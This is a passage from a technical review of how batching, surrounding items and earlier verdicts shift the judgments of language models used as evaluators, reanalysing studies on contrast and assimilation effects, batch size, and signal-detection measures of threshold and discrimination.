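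If a judge only found harmful sentences easier to spot, it would catch more of them without flagging more harmless ones. If it had lowered its threshold for flagging, both rates would rise. Ghorbanpour and Fraser don't report the false alarm rate, but their other figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that the share of sentences a judge flags equals the share that are harmful. In a list that is 5% harmful, the judge would then flag only 5.3% of the harmless sentences even if every flag were wrong. In a list that is half harmful, there would be one false alarm for each miss. Llama's recall in lists stayed below its recall on isolated sentences, which in balanced samples was 92% for hate speech and 87% for offensive language. Under the same assumption, when half the list was harmful, Llama must have flagged at least 8% of the harmless sentences for hate speech and 13% for offensive language.

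The flagged share only roughly matched the true one, so these numbers are approximate, but they suggest that harmless sentences were also more likely to be flagged when more of the sentences around them were harmful, as this view predicts. The models probably weren't copying earlier verdicts, because they wrote down only the numbers of the sentences they flagged, so a long run of "harmless" verdicts never appeared in the context. A better explanation is that they estimated the base rate from the sentences themselves.

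This is the best evidence for the view that comes from actual lists. It conflicts with the screening experiment by Hida and colleagues, where batching made Llama-3.3-70B more willing to include papers when relevant ones were scarce. Here, the models flagged much less in lists than in isolation when harmful sentences were scarce. Part of that drop could come from the wording, because isolated sentences and lists had different prompts. The comparison between lists with different shares of harmful sentences doesn't have this problem. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current one.

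### Eighty-four thousand verdicts

The largest study that people could cite for this view is Temkit's, which used the conversation format. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and open-weight developers answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, judging whether a piece of code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item alone and after a prepared history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items with their verdicts. The verdicts in a history were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly balanced. Ten repetitions per condition produced 84,088 answers.

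In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common answer differed from the one in isolation. The figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. The models' answers in isolation agreed with each other about 97% of the time, so ordinary variation can't explain most of these differences.

The published scores do not support Temkit's conclusion that models shift towards the majority verdict, which the project's code repository sums up as "Assimilation, not contrast". Temkit also concludes that the shift is stronger when the history is mostly "no".

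Each score is the share of a target answer after a history minus the share of the same answer in isolation. The target is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after the other two kinds, so the last column of the table converts the scores to a common direction.

| History | Target answer | Average score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
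| Balanced | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Under the formula, the two negative scores are moves away from "no", although the paper's text treats them as moves towards it. "No" became rarer after every kind of history, and rarest after histories full of "no".

An appendix suggests that the formula is right and the text is wrong. It lists five comments for which GPT-4.1 Nano answered "no" ten times out of ten in isolation and "yes" ten times out of ten after a mostly "no" history. Each has a score of −1.00, as the formula requires, and the appendix describes them as moves away from the history.

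A separate test measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with "yes". For code items judged in isolation, this was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. It rose in both models after mostly "yes" histories and after mostly "no" ones.

These low starting points also help with the balanced histories. On the same code items, Llama's score after fifty balanced verdicts was −0.45. If Llama already said "no" to about 86% of the code in isolation, "no" could not have risen by 45 points, so it must have fallen. (This assumes that few of its answers opened with some other word.)

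### What is left of the result

The study's main effect size is d = −0.17, where d is the average score divided by the scores' standard deviation. That average, about five points, counts falls in "no" and rises in "yes" with opposite signs, so they partly cancel. If both are counted as rises in "yes", the average rise is about nine points.

So a history does matter, and its effect is larger than it first appeared. Much of the effect seems to come from earlier judging rather than from a long context. Temkit replaced the history with fifty trivia questions and answers for two models. By the formula, "yes" answers about code rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, which is within the range of chance, and by 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B. After fifty balanced verdicts, they had risen by 30 and 45 points, respectively.

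The majority has a smaller effect, and it moves verdicts away from the majority answer. "Yes" rose by six points more after mostly "no" histories than after mostly "yes" ones. The gap is wider for the items that Temkit classed as ambiguous. For these, the paper's regression implies that "yes" rose by about 21 points after a mostly "no" history, 16 after a balanced one and 4 after a mostly "yes" one. This pattern is a contrast effect on top of a general move towards "yes". The paper does not test this gap directly, and it could well differ between the twelve models.

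A drift towards "yes" could also explain another of the paper's results. Temkit reports assimilation where the history's verdict matched the item's correct answer and contrast where it did not, but the answer key counts every ambiguous item as a "yes". If models become more likely to say "yes" to good and ambiguous items after any history, the scores will be positive (assimilation) when the history was mostly "yes" and negative (contrast) when it was mostly "no".

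The test of whether the position of lopsided turns in a history matters has a similar problem. Temkit put five mostly "no" turns at the start or the end of a fifty-turn history, or spread them through it, and left the other 45 turns balanced. The scores for two models judging code were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, close to the −0.39 for fully lopsided histories. Temkit infers that any five such turns are enough. But the same two models had scored −0.30 and −0.45 after fifty balanced turns, an average of about −0.38, so the five lopsided turns seem to have added nothing.

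The finding that history length makes no difference is better supported, because scores after five turns were about the same as after fifty within each kind of lopsided history. One exception is the probability test with Llama 3.2 3B, where going from five turns to fifty raised the probability of "yes" by 0.04 after mostly "no" histories and by 0.13 after mostly "yes" ones. This result, from one small model, is the closest in the data to following the majority.

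Borderline items moved more than the rest, as expected if a threshold is shifting. Items on which a model was nearly evenly split in isolation had an average score of −0.135, compared with −0.041 for items it always answered the same way. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the shift in either direction, but some of that must be due to chance, because when a judge is evenly split on an item, two sets of ten answers will differ by about 18 points on average even without any history.

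One possible reason that a history of any kind makes a judge approve more items is that the examples show which standard to apply. The histories contained verdicts that Temkit considered correct, and GPT-4.1 Nano approved very little code when judging items in isolation, so a few examples of approved code may have corrected an overly strict judge. Verdicts on clearly bad items barely changed, which fits this explanation. Histories with wrong verdicts would be an easy way to test it, but Temkit didn't include any.

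About 7% of all answers contained no clear "yes" or "no", and Temkit excluded them. Most came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, and they were more common in isolation (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%). Temkit tested how much the exclusions could matter by filling in every missing answer to make the effect as large as possible, then as small as possible. The effect size ranged from −0.32 to about −0.03. Neither extreme is realistic, but −0.03 is close to no effect. Because the effect size combines two directions, this range does not limit the gap in "yes" answers between the two lopsided histories, which is the figure of most interest here.

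All these histories were prepared in advance. In a smaller experiment, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own verdicts as the history. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. The models may have been following their own earlier verdicts, but, as Temkit acknowledges, the clearly bad items began at about that position, so a judge with no memory would have rejected them too.

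### Verdicts and facts pull in different directions

In Temkit's histories, a "no" always came with a bad item and a "yes" with a good one. If a judge both copied earlier verdicts and contrasted the new item with earlier ones, the two effects would have pushed its scores in opposite directions, and the scores would show only the net effect. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated the two effects. They asked seven models to approve or deny borderline requests, such as a refund for a rental where the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Each request came with a written policy and three past cases that were near-copies with a few facts changed.

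The first test kept the facts of the past cases and changed only the recorded decisions. Switching all three from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 39 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These four models followed the majority. The other three, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no such effect, and with a second set of past cases Sol moved 8 points away from the recorded decisions.

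The researchers then removed the decisions from the past cases and changed the facts. The models approved the new request less often after past cases that deserved approval than after past cases that deserved denial. The gap was between 13 and 41 points in all six Claude and GPT models, including those that had ignored the recorded decisions. For example, ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience next to a stay with no water. This is another contrast effect, in much newer models than those in the threshold-priming experiment.

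A recorded verdict seems to influence a judge more when its item closely resembles the new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) covers the extreme case, where both scores are for the same item, and reports that leaving the earlier score in the context shifted the new one in seven of eight models. In the refund experiment, changing the decisions recorded on near-copies of the new request moved DeepSeek's approvals by about 40 points. When Yao and colleagues instead showed it near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the decisions moved its approvals by only 6 points, which could be chance. The contrast effect from the other items' facts also fell, but only from 30 points to 17. Most items in an ordinary batch are more like the different request than like near-copies, so if DeepSeek is typical, the facts of the other items should usually matter more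 than the verdicts on them.

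## The view that batching changes little

People who use judges for bulk labelling mostly want to know whether putting many items in one prompt lowers accuracy. Several recent studies found that it lowers accuracy only slightly, up to a certain batch size. If a judge is as accurate with ninety-nine other items in the prompt as with none, that suggests the other items don't affect its verdicts, but doesn't prove it.

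### What a hundred items in one prompt cost

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models code 3,962 tweets about content moderation that trained research assistants had already coded. The models coded the tweets in batches of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000. In four separate tasks, they judged whether a tweet was relevant, whether it treated moderation as a problem or a solution, what stance it took on a US law about platforms' liability, and what its topic was.

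Six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100 tweets, and the token cost fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets in a prompt. For comparison, the human coders disagreed with each other on 6% to 21% of the tweets, depending on the task. A researcher with 100,000 tweets and four questions about each could reduce the cost from about $337 to under $50 by batching the tweets in groups of 25 and asking all four questions at once.

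Scores fell in larger batches. The Google and Alibaba models lost three or four points in batches of 1,000 tweets. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost between 27 and 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because they often failed to return a usable list of labels. These figures are averages over the four tasks. Losses were largest on the yes-or-no question about relevance, where most models lost five to nine points in batches of 1,000.

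GPT-5 mini also became much less accurate at about this batch size on a very different task. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) had four models screen 790 references, 93 of them relevant, for a medical review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. They tried nine batch sizes, from one reference to all 790, and ran each ten times. GPT-5 mini found 88% of the relevant references in batches of 200 but only 48% in batches of 400. A stricter threshold alone wouldn't explain this drop, because the model also let through more irrelevant references, which means it had become worse at telling the two apart.

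The bigger models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 98% of the relevant references at every batch size, including all 790 at once. GPT-5 found 95% when it judged references one at a time and 97% to 99% in batches, but it stopped returning valid answers when the batch size reached 400.

Two other studies also support batching, but less strongly than they first appear to. In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) found that accuracy on sentiment, irony and emotion stayed flat as batches grew from one document to 100, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They believe that modern models judge each document in a batch independently. But each of these tests used only 100 documents, so a change of two or three points could easily be chance. In a fourth test, finding research papers on a given subject, only one of the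 100 papers was relevant, and two models' scores varied too much to show anything.

Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of congressional bills by policy area. They report that one title per prompt was not the most accurate choice in more than half of their setups. But they compared five batch sizes, so single titles would be best only about a fifth of the time if size made no difference. The result is a reason to try batching, but it doesn't show that batches are more accurate.

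### When the other items help

In the tweet experiment, several models assigned topics more accurately as the batches grew. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together may have helped the models work out where one topic ends and the next begins. Only 611 tweets had topic labels, so the results for the largest batches depend on one or two prompts per model. If this explanation is right, it counts against the view that the other items don't matter, because a different set of tweets could lead a judge to draw the boundary between topics elsewhere.

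Gemini 2.5 Flash improved even more in the screening study. It missed about 14 of the 93 relevant references when it judged them one at a time, but only about two in batches of 200. Its threshold may have moved towards inclusion because relevant references were scarce, as in the screening experiment by Hida and colleagues. Another possible explanation is that the instructions told the model to include a reference if it came from the same study as one it had already included. The relevant references were mostly groups of papers about the same 53 trials, and the model couldn't use that instruction when it saw only one reference at a time.

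*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* makes the strongest claim that context helps. The most successful version of its procedure starts with 90 passages that a search system has retrieved for a query. The researchers shuffle the passages, split them into three batches of 30, and have the judge score each passage from 0 to 3. They reshuffle all 90 and repeat until each passage has been scored 15 times, each time alongside a different set of other passages, and then average its scores.

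They measured how well the scores put the best passages in the top ten, on a scale from 0 to 100. On a set of legal queries, GPT-4o's results were:

| Method | One score per passage | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| One passage per prompt | 44.9 | 46.8 |
| Reshuffled batches of 30 | 43.8 | 51.3 |

With one score per passage, batching did slightly worse than judging passages alone. With 15 scores per passage, it did 4.5 points better and needed only a thirtieth as many model calls. Of the three judges, only Claude Sonnet 3 did not benefit from batching on these queries. Its best batched score was 41.3, compared with 43.5 when it judged one passage at a time. On two public collections, all three judges did better with reshuffled batches.

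The researchers think that changing the surrounding passages makes the 15 scores more varied, so that their errors cancel better. This is a good argument for batching with repetition, but it assumes that the judge's verdicts depend on the batch. If a judge gave a passage the same score whatever else was in the batch, new neighbours would add nothing, and averaging could remove only the ordinary randomness that single-passage prompts also have.

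The batches also had to be fairly small. When all 90 passages went into one prompt, the judges could barely tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end of the list.

### Judges that stick to their verdicts

Verdicts may also be stable because they depend more on a judge's training than on context. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges that had to mark user requests as safe or unsafe. Each request was given a short note that either explained an unfamiliar word or event in it or belonged to a different request. On a set of requests in four languages, the judges kept their original verdict more than 70% of the time with either kind of note. Verdicts changed more often when the request contained rare words, which suggests that context matters most where a judge's training provides little relevant information.

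The judges also changed too few verdicts when the rules changed. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe", more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. The researchers then gave the judges the same definitions with the labels "1" and "2" and no mention of safety, and the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. So the judges could follow the new definitions well enough, but they tended to keep the standard they had learned when the label was "unsafe".

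A judge that keeps 70% of its verdicts might also be unaffected by the other items in a batch. But nearly 30% of its verdicts could still change, which is more than the flip rates in literature screening. An explanatory note is also a different kind of context from thirty-nine other requests that the judge has to grade, and a judge unaffected by one may not be unaffected by the other. In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, the decisions recorded in past cases didn't affect some models, but the facts of those cases did.

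### Several criteria for one answer

The main evidence that batching does harm comes from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, published in September 2026. Its judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, such as whether an answer mentioned a particular side effect. They checked each criterion in a separate prompt, then all the criteria for an answer in one prompt. Batching was less accurate in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Batched verdicts were also less consistent across five repeated runs in seven of the eight.

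Qwen2.5-3B, the small judge that became more permissive, correctly identified more of the criteria that an answer met but also marked more unmet criteria as met. The increase was largest for criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

This experiment batches criteria for a single answer, so the prompt contains no other answers for the judge to compare it with. The judge's verdicts on earlier criteria may influence its later ones, or ten questions may be harder to answer than one. Neither effect would show whether the judge scores a curt reply differently when the other replies in the batch are warm.

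The harm also seems to depend on the length of the material being judged. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six newer judges, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on batched criteria. For research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, the changes in accuracy were small, and some were gains and others losses. For logs of AI agents writing code, averaging about 49,000 tokens, every judge did worse once a prompt contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Evidence about one criterion can be scattered throughout such a log, so each extra criterion requires another search through it.

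Judges can handle more questions when the texts are short. Pipal and colleagues also asked their models to code each tweet on several dimensions at once, in batches of 25 tweets. With ten dimensions, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy with one. With 25 dimensions, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. The loss disappeared when the researchers replaced the extra dimensions with background reading of the same length, so it came from the number of questions rather than the length of the prompt.

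### Batch size is not the mix

Comparing single items with batches, as Hida's study did, combines a batch-size effect, from the number of items in the context, with a mix effect, from what those items are like. To measure a mix effect, an experimenter has to keep the number of items the same and change the items. The studies of tweets and medical references instead varied the number of items in a batch and kept the items the same.

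Fagerberg and colleagues put their references in a random order to avoid batches with unusually many or few relevant ones, and kept that order for every run. This makes sense for a study of batch size, but it removes most of the variation that could reveal an effect of the mix. The ten runs show how much the model varies on the same arrangement, not how its verdicts would change with a different one.

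Pipal and colleagues also shuffled the tweets once and cut the list into batches. Of the tweets with a relevance label, 59% were relevant. With random shuffling, about 19 in 20 batches of 100 should have been between 49% and 69% relevant, and the same share of batches of 1,000 between about 56% and 62%. No large batch of tweets had a shift close to the fall from 50% to 6% in Levari's dot experiment, so we can infer very little from the stable accuracy about what would happen with a shift that large.

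(Even the single-tweet condition was not quite isolated evaluation. Every relevance prompt included two example tweets that were relevant and two that were not, which may have given the judge a steady point of comparison.)

The mix of tweets did vary between small batches. A random batch of five had about a 7% chance of being entirely relevant and a 1% chance of containing no relevant tweets. But the published results average over all the batches, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen with the customer-service replies. Half of the 1,000 replies are in batches where 80% are flawed, and half are in batches where 20% are.

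| Batches | Flagged alone | Flagged in batch | Verdicts changed | Correct alone | Correct in batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly flawed (500 replies) | 400 | 360 | 40 | 450 | 450 |
| Mostly good (500 replies) | 100 | 140 | 40 | 450 | 450 |
| All 1,000 replies | 500 | 500 | 80 | 900 | 900 |

The judge shows a contrast effect, and 8% of its verdicts change. In each half, 20 of the changed verdicts correct a mistake and 20 introduce a new one, so accuracy stays at 90%. The judge also flags 500 replies either way.

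The even split between corrections and new mistakes is plausible if a judge's threshold is roughly where its accuracy is highest. Items right next to that threshold are about as likely to be flawed as sound, so a small move in either direction corrects about as many verdicts as it spoils. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect small shifts in a threshold, but it is almost the only measure that most of these studies report.

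High accuracy does limit how many verdicts can change, though. A yes-or-no verdict that differs between two conditions must be wrong in one of them, so the number of changed verdicts can't exceed the total number of errors in both. GPT-5 made about 19 errors on the 790 medical references when it judged them singly and about 17 in batches of 100, so at most about 36 of its verdicts, or less than 5%, can have changed. This is evidence of stability, but on an easy set, since Fagerberg and colleagues classed 651 of the references as easy to exclude. If a judge is right 80% of the time in both conditions, up to 40% of its verdicts could change.

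### The same batch size with different neighbours

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) did separate the two effects in *BatchEval*. They had GPT-4 score chatbot replies over five rounds, always in batches of ten, and averaged the scores. After each round, they regrouped the replies either at random, or to give each batch a wide range of quality, or to put replies with similar scores together. The table shows the correlation between the final scores and human ratings, where 1 is perfect.

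| How GPT-4 saw the replies | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Batches of mixed quality | 0.752 |
| Random batches | 0.731 |
| One at a time | 0.682 |
| Batches of similar quality | 0.671 |

Judging replies in random batches rather than one at a time raised the correlation by about 0.05. Changing the mix while keeping the batch size at ten shifted it by 0.08. So the mix mattered at least as much as batching itself, and batches of similar replies lost the whole benefit of batching.

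Yuan and colleagues also calculated what they call batch bias, the gap between a batch's average score and the average the same replies received over all the rounds. The bias was larger for the groupings that agreed less with human ratings. They ignored whether the gap was positive or negative, so the measure can't distinguish contrast from assimilation. Contrast seems the more likely explanation for the weaker agreement, because it would lower the scores of good replies among other good ones and raise those of bad replies among bad ones. This would shrink the difference between good and bad replies and weaken the correlation, while assimilation would exaggerate the difference. But GPT-4 may also have made random errors in separating ten replies of nearly equal quality. The model dates from 2023, and a current one might behave differently.

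The experiment with reshuffled passages shows a weaker sign of the same thing. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* includes a version in which the search system's 30 top-ranked passages formed one batch, the next 30 another and the last 30 a third, with the order shuffled inside each batch. Fully mixed batches did better in seven of nine comparisons, by 1.1 points on average, even when the judge scored each passage only once. Pooling can't explain that difference, because each passage had only one score. Contrast would produce it, since a good passage would lose points for being among other good ones. With 30 passages in batches of ten, however, the difference disappeared.

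The tweet data could provide a larger and more recent test. Pipal and colleagues published every model's raw answers and the order of the tweets, so anyone could check whether a model's verdict on a doubtful tweet, in batches of five or ten, depended on how many of the other tweets in the batch were relevant.

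## What in the context moves the verdict

Moving the curt reply from a batch of rude replies to a batch of warm ones changes both the replies around it and the verdicts the judge has already written by the time it reaches the curt one. Judging the reply in any batch, rather than alone, also makes the prompt longer, and the reply may be one line of a numbered list and may come first or fortieth. Each of these differences could change the verdict, and the three views differ mainly on which of them do.

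Most of the experiments so far change several possible causes at once. In the lists that Chen and his co-authors used and in Temkit's histories, for example, better items came with better verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that showing an earlier score for the same answer can shift a verdict even without a mix of items. The table gives a comparison that isolates each possible cause.

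| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The other items | Their quality, with no verdicts shown | Their number, order and format |
| The judge's earlier verdicts | The verdicts in the context | The items |
| The mere presence of a history | Whether the context opens with unrelated text | The item and the instructions |
| Position or format | The order of the items, or a list instead of a conversation | The set of items |

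The first comparison is difficult with lists because the judge writes its verdicts one after another. One way to avoid this problem is to show the judge all the items but ask for a verdict on only one.

### Measuring the threshold

A judge that flags more replies may have lowered its threshold, or it may have become better at spotting flaws. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the judge flags the item if that amount exceeds its threshold. The amounts form one bell curve for sound items and another, centered higher, for flawed ones.

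A hit is a flag on a flawed item, and a false alarm is a flag on a sound one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. z converts a proportion to a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and a higher value means better discrimination. The second, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the curves, so it is negative for a judge that flags readily and positive for one that flags sparingly.

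Suppose a judge flags 80% of the flawed replies and 20% of the sound ones in one batch. Its d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and its c is 0. In another batch, it flags 90% of the flawed replies and 34% of the sound ones. Its d′ is now 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69, almost the same as before, but its c has fallen to −0.43. The judge catches more flaws in the second batch because it flags replies more readily, not because it is better at telling flawed replies from sound ones.

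These formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) sets out a version for curves of different widths, which may suit judging better because replies can be flawed to very different degrees. If the curve for flawed items is wider, a judge that only raises its threshold will also seem to discriminate slightly better under the equal-width formula.

We also can't tell from c why a threshold moved. It falls by the same amount whether good neighbours make every reply look a little worse or the replies look the same and the judge needs less evidence to flag them. Only comparisons like those in the table can help distinguish the two.

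### After one audit and one repair

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) measured both quantities after a single earlier item. Three open-weight models checked worked maths solutions that human annotators had already marked as correct or flawed. In one condition, the context held only the solution to check. In another, it began with a finished exchange in which the same model had audited a solution to a different problem and then written a corrected version. The current task was identical, character for character, in every condition.

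A filler condition tested whether any earlier exchange would lower the false-alarm rate. In it, the audit and repair were replaced by an exchange of the same length in which the model had restated a maths problem in its own words. Compared with this filler, the audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of three models and five prompt wordings, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The filler itself had little effect. With the main wording, it changed the rate by +1.6, −0.2 and −0.3 points in the three models, compared with an empty context.

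In another control, the model restated its audit instead of repairing the solution. False alarms were still significantly lower than after the filler in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the real repair lowered them significantly further in 10. Both the audit and the repair therefore seem to matter, though not equally for every model.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated the experiment with 929 flawed solutions to find out whether the judges had become better or just more lenient. The table shows how the results for the main wording changed when the context contained an audit and repair instead of being empty. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

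| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

In all 15 combinations, c moved towards flagging less, significantly so in 13, while d′ never changed significantly. This is good evidence that the threshold moved, but weaker evidence that discrimination stayed the same. The formulas make the uncertainty in d′ exactly twice that in c, so a change in d′ has to be twice as large to count as significant. The estimates of d′ also rose in 13 of the 15 combinations, and for Qwen3.6-27B in the table, d′ rose by more than c did. Unequal curves could account for part of this, but the judges may really have become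 slightly better.

A smaller follow-up makes the threshold explanation more convincing. When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, they flagged only about 6% of the correct solutions in an empty context. The audit and repair still moved c significantly, while d′ changed by less than 0.01 in either model.

Leniency happened to help these judges. One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's original false alarms by hand and found that no reasonable stricter reading could justify 41 of them.

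### What the earlier verdict adds

In the ordinary version of the experiment, the earlier solution was correct. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested flawed earlier solutions, in which the judge had found and repaired a real error. Ministral's false-alarm rate was then 4.1 to 5.9 points lower than after the ordinary history, across all five wordings. When neither history included a repair, the gap was 5.6 to 9.0 points. This is a contrast effect, since a correct solution fared better after a flawed one.

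The two Qwen models did not show this reliably. The test hardly worked for Qwen3.6-27B, because 37 of its 50 "repairs" still ended with the claim that the flawed solution was correct.

The Ministral result agrees with Temkit's results, although Mazaheri and Mazaheri present it as a contradiction. Temkit concluded that judges drift towards the verdicts in their history, but by Temkit's own formula, approvals rose most after histories full of rejections. Both studies also found that judges become more lenient after earlier judging and that unrelated text has a much smaller effect.

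Ministral's mistakes hint at whether the earlier item or the earlier verdict was responsible. In the ordinary version, all 50 earlier solutions were correct, but Ministral wrongly reported an error in 33 of them. After those 33, its false-alarm rate was 10.3 points lower than in an empty context. After the other 17, it was 0.8 points higher, which could be chance. Since all the solutions were correct, Ministral seems to have reacted to its earlier verdict. However, the verdicts were not assigned at random, and the solutions it rejected may also have looked worse than the others.

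The direction of the main effect may not hold for every judge. Mazaheri and Mazaheri started with five models and dropped two from the Gemma family because their false-alarm rates did not respond even to explicit instructions to be lenient or strict. On one of the two, Gemma-4-31B, an earlier audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. All five models are open-weight, and the study used only one kind of maths task.

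### Fifty student reports

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, studied longer histories in a more ordinary setting. They had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. The model graded the reports in fresh contexts, in one growing conversation ordered alphabetically by file name, and in another in reverse order. The researchers ran each setup three times and averaged the grades.

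Grades given with a history differed significantly from grades given without one (p < 0.001 in both orders). Grades did not differ significantly between the two orders (p = 0.151), so Zhou and colleagues infer that order matters less than the history.

That inference is shaky, because the test looks for a general rise or fall in grades. File names have nothing to do with quality, so reversing the alphabet gives no reason to expect one. It could still help some students and hurt others. A measure of whether the students kept their relative standing, where 1 is perfect agreement, suggests that it did:

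| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two fresh-context runs (all 180 reports in the course) | at least 0.67 |
| Alphabetical and reverse order | 0.53 |
| Reverse order and fresh contexts | 0.51 |
| Alphabetical order and fresh contexts | 0.37 |

The first row compares single runs. The other rows compare averages of three runs, which should agree more closely than single runs if order and history made no difference. By this measure, reversing the order changed the ranking about as much as adding a history did.

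Zhou and colleagues also conclude that fresh contexts match human grading more closely. When Grok worked in fresh contexts, its lowest-ranked fifth of reports included 41.7% of those that teaching assistants had given low grades, compared with 33.3% in alphabetical order and 25.0% in reverse order. These percentages fit a group of only 12 low-graded reports; if so, Grok found five, four and three of them. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the grades rose or fell. The histories contained earlier reports, grades and feedback, and none used filler for comparison. We therefore can't tell what in the history mattered, only that something did.

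### Ratings in a list and ratings in turn

The experiment by Marks and Vollberg, in which models rated how winning or losing money would feel, is more useful for separating format from history. They fitted each set of ratings with a power curve, in which the rating is proportional to a power of the amount of money. With an exponent of 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating, and with a small exponent, larger sums soon add little to the rating.

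| How GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the sums | Exponent | Rating of £10 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each sum alone | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| In turn, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times |
| All sums in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times |

A list changes the format of the answer as well as the context, but the format can't explain all of the change in the exponent. A model that has to write forty numbers in a column might spread them out because such columns usually look that way. But the exponent also roughly doubled or tripled when the models rated the sums in turn, still giving one rating per prompt as they did in isolation. Longer prompts might explain that increase, but it is hard to see why length alone would make ratings more proportional. The same ordering appeared when Marks and Vollberg replaced the sums with rises and falls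 in share prices.

The results summarized in the middle row also varied widely. When it could see its earlier ratings, the same model sometimes gave almost proportional ratings and sometimes used little more than two levels, one for gains and one for losses. This may be because the first few ratings set a scale and the later ones kept to it. If judges do the same when grading, they could apply different standards in two conversations with the same mix of items.

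The output format can shift a judge's threshold even when no other items are involved. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared judges that wrote a critique before each verdict with judges that wrote it afterwards. The judges that gave the verdict first recognised more of the criteria that an answer met, but also wrongly passed more of the unmet ones. Someone who switches from isolated to batch evaluation and also asks for shorter explanations could easily mistake a shift like this for an effect of the batch.

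### Changing one earlier answer

To isolate the effect of an earlier verdict, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question, then measured the probability that it would answer "Yes" to the second. The two versions of the conversation differed by only one token, the unit of text that a model reads.

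This one change moved the second answer by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except a very small Qwen model, where the average was 71. The direction varied. In three base models, which had only learned to predict text, the second answer moved towards the first in 63%, 74% and 93% of the pairs. In versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, the figures were 44%, 52% and 48%. The main reason to expect judges to follow the majority is that language models tend to continue patterns. That tendency does appear in the base models, but training them as assistants seems to weaken it, and nearly all judges have had that training.

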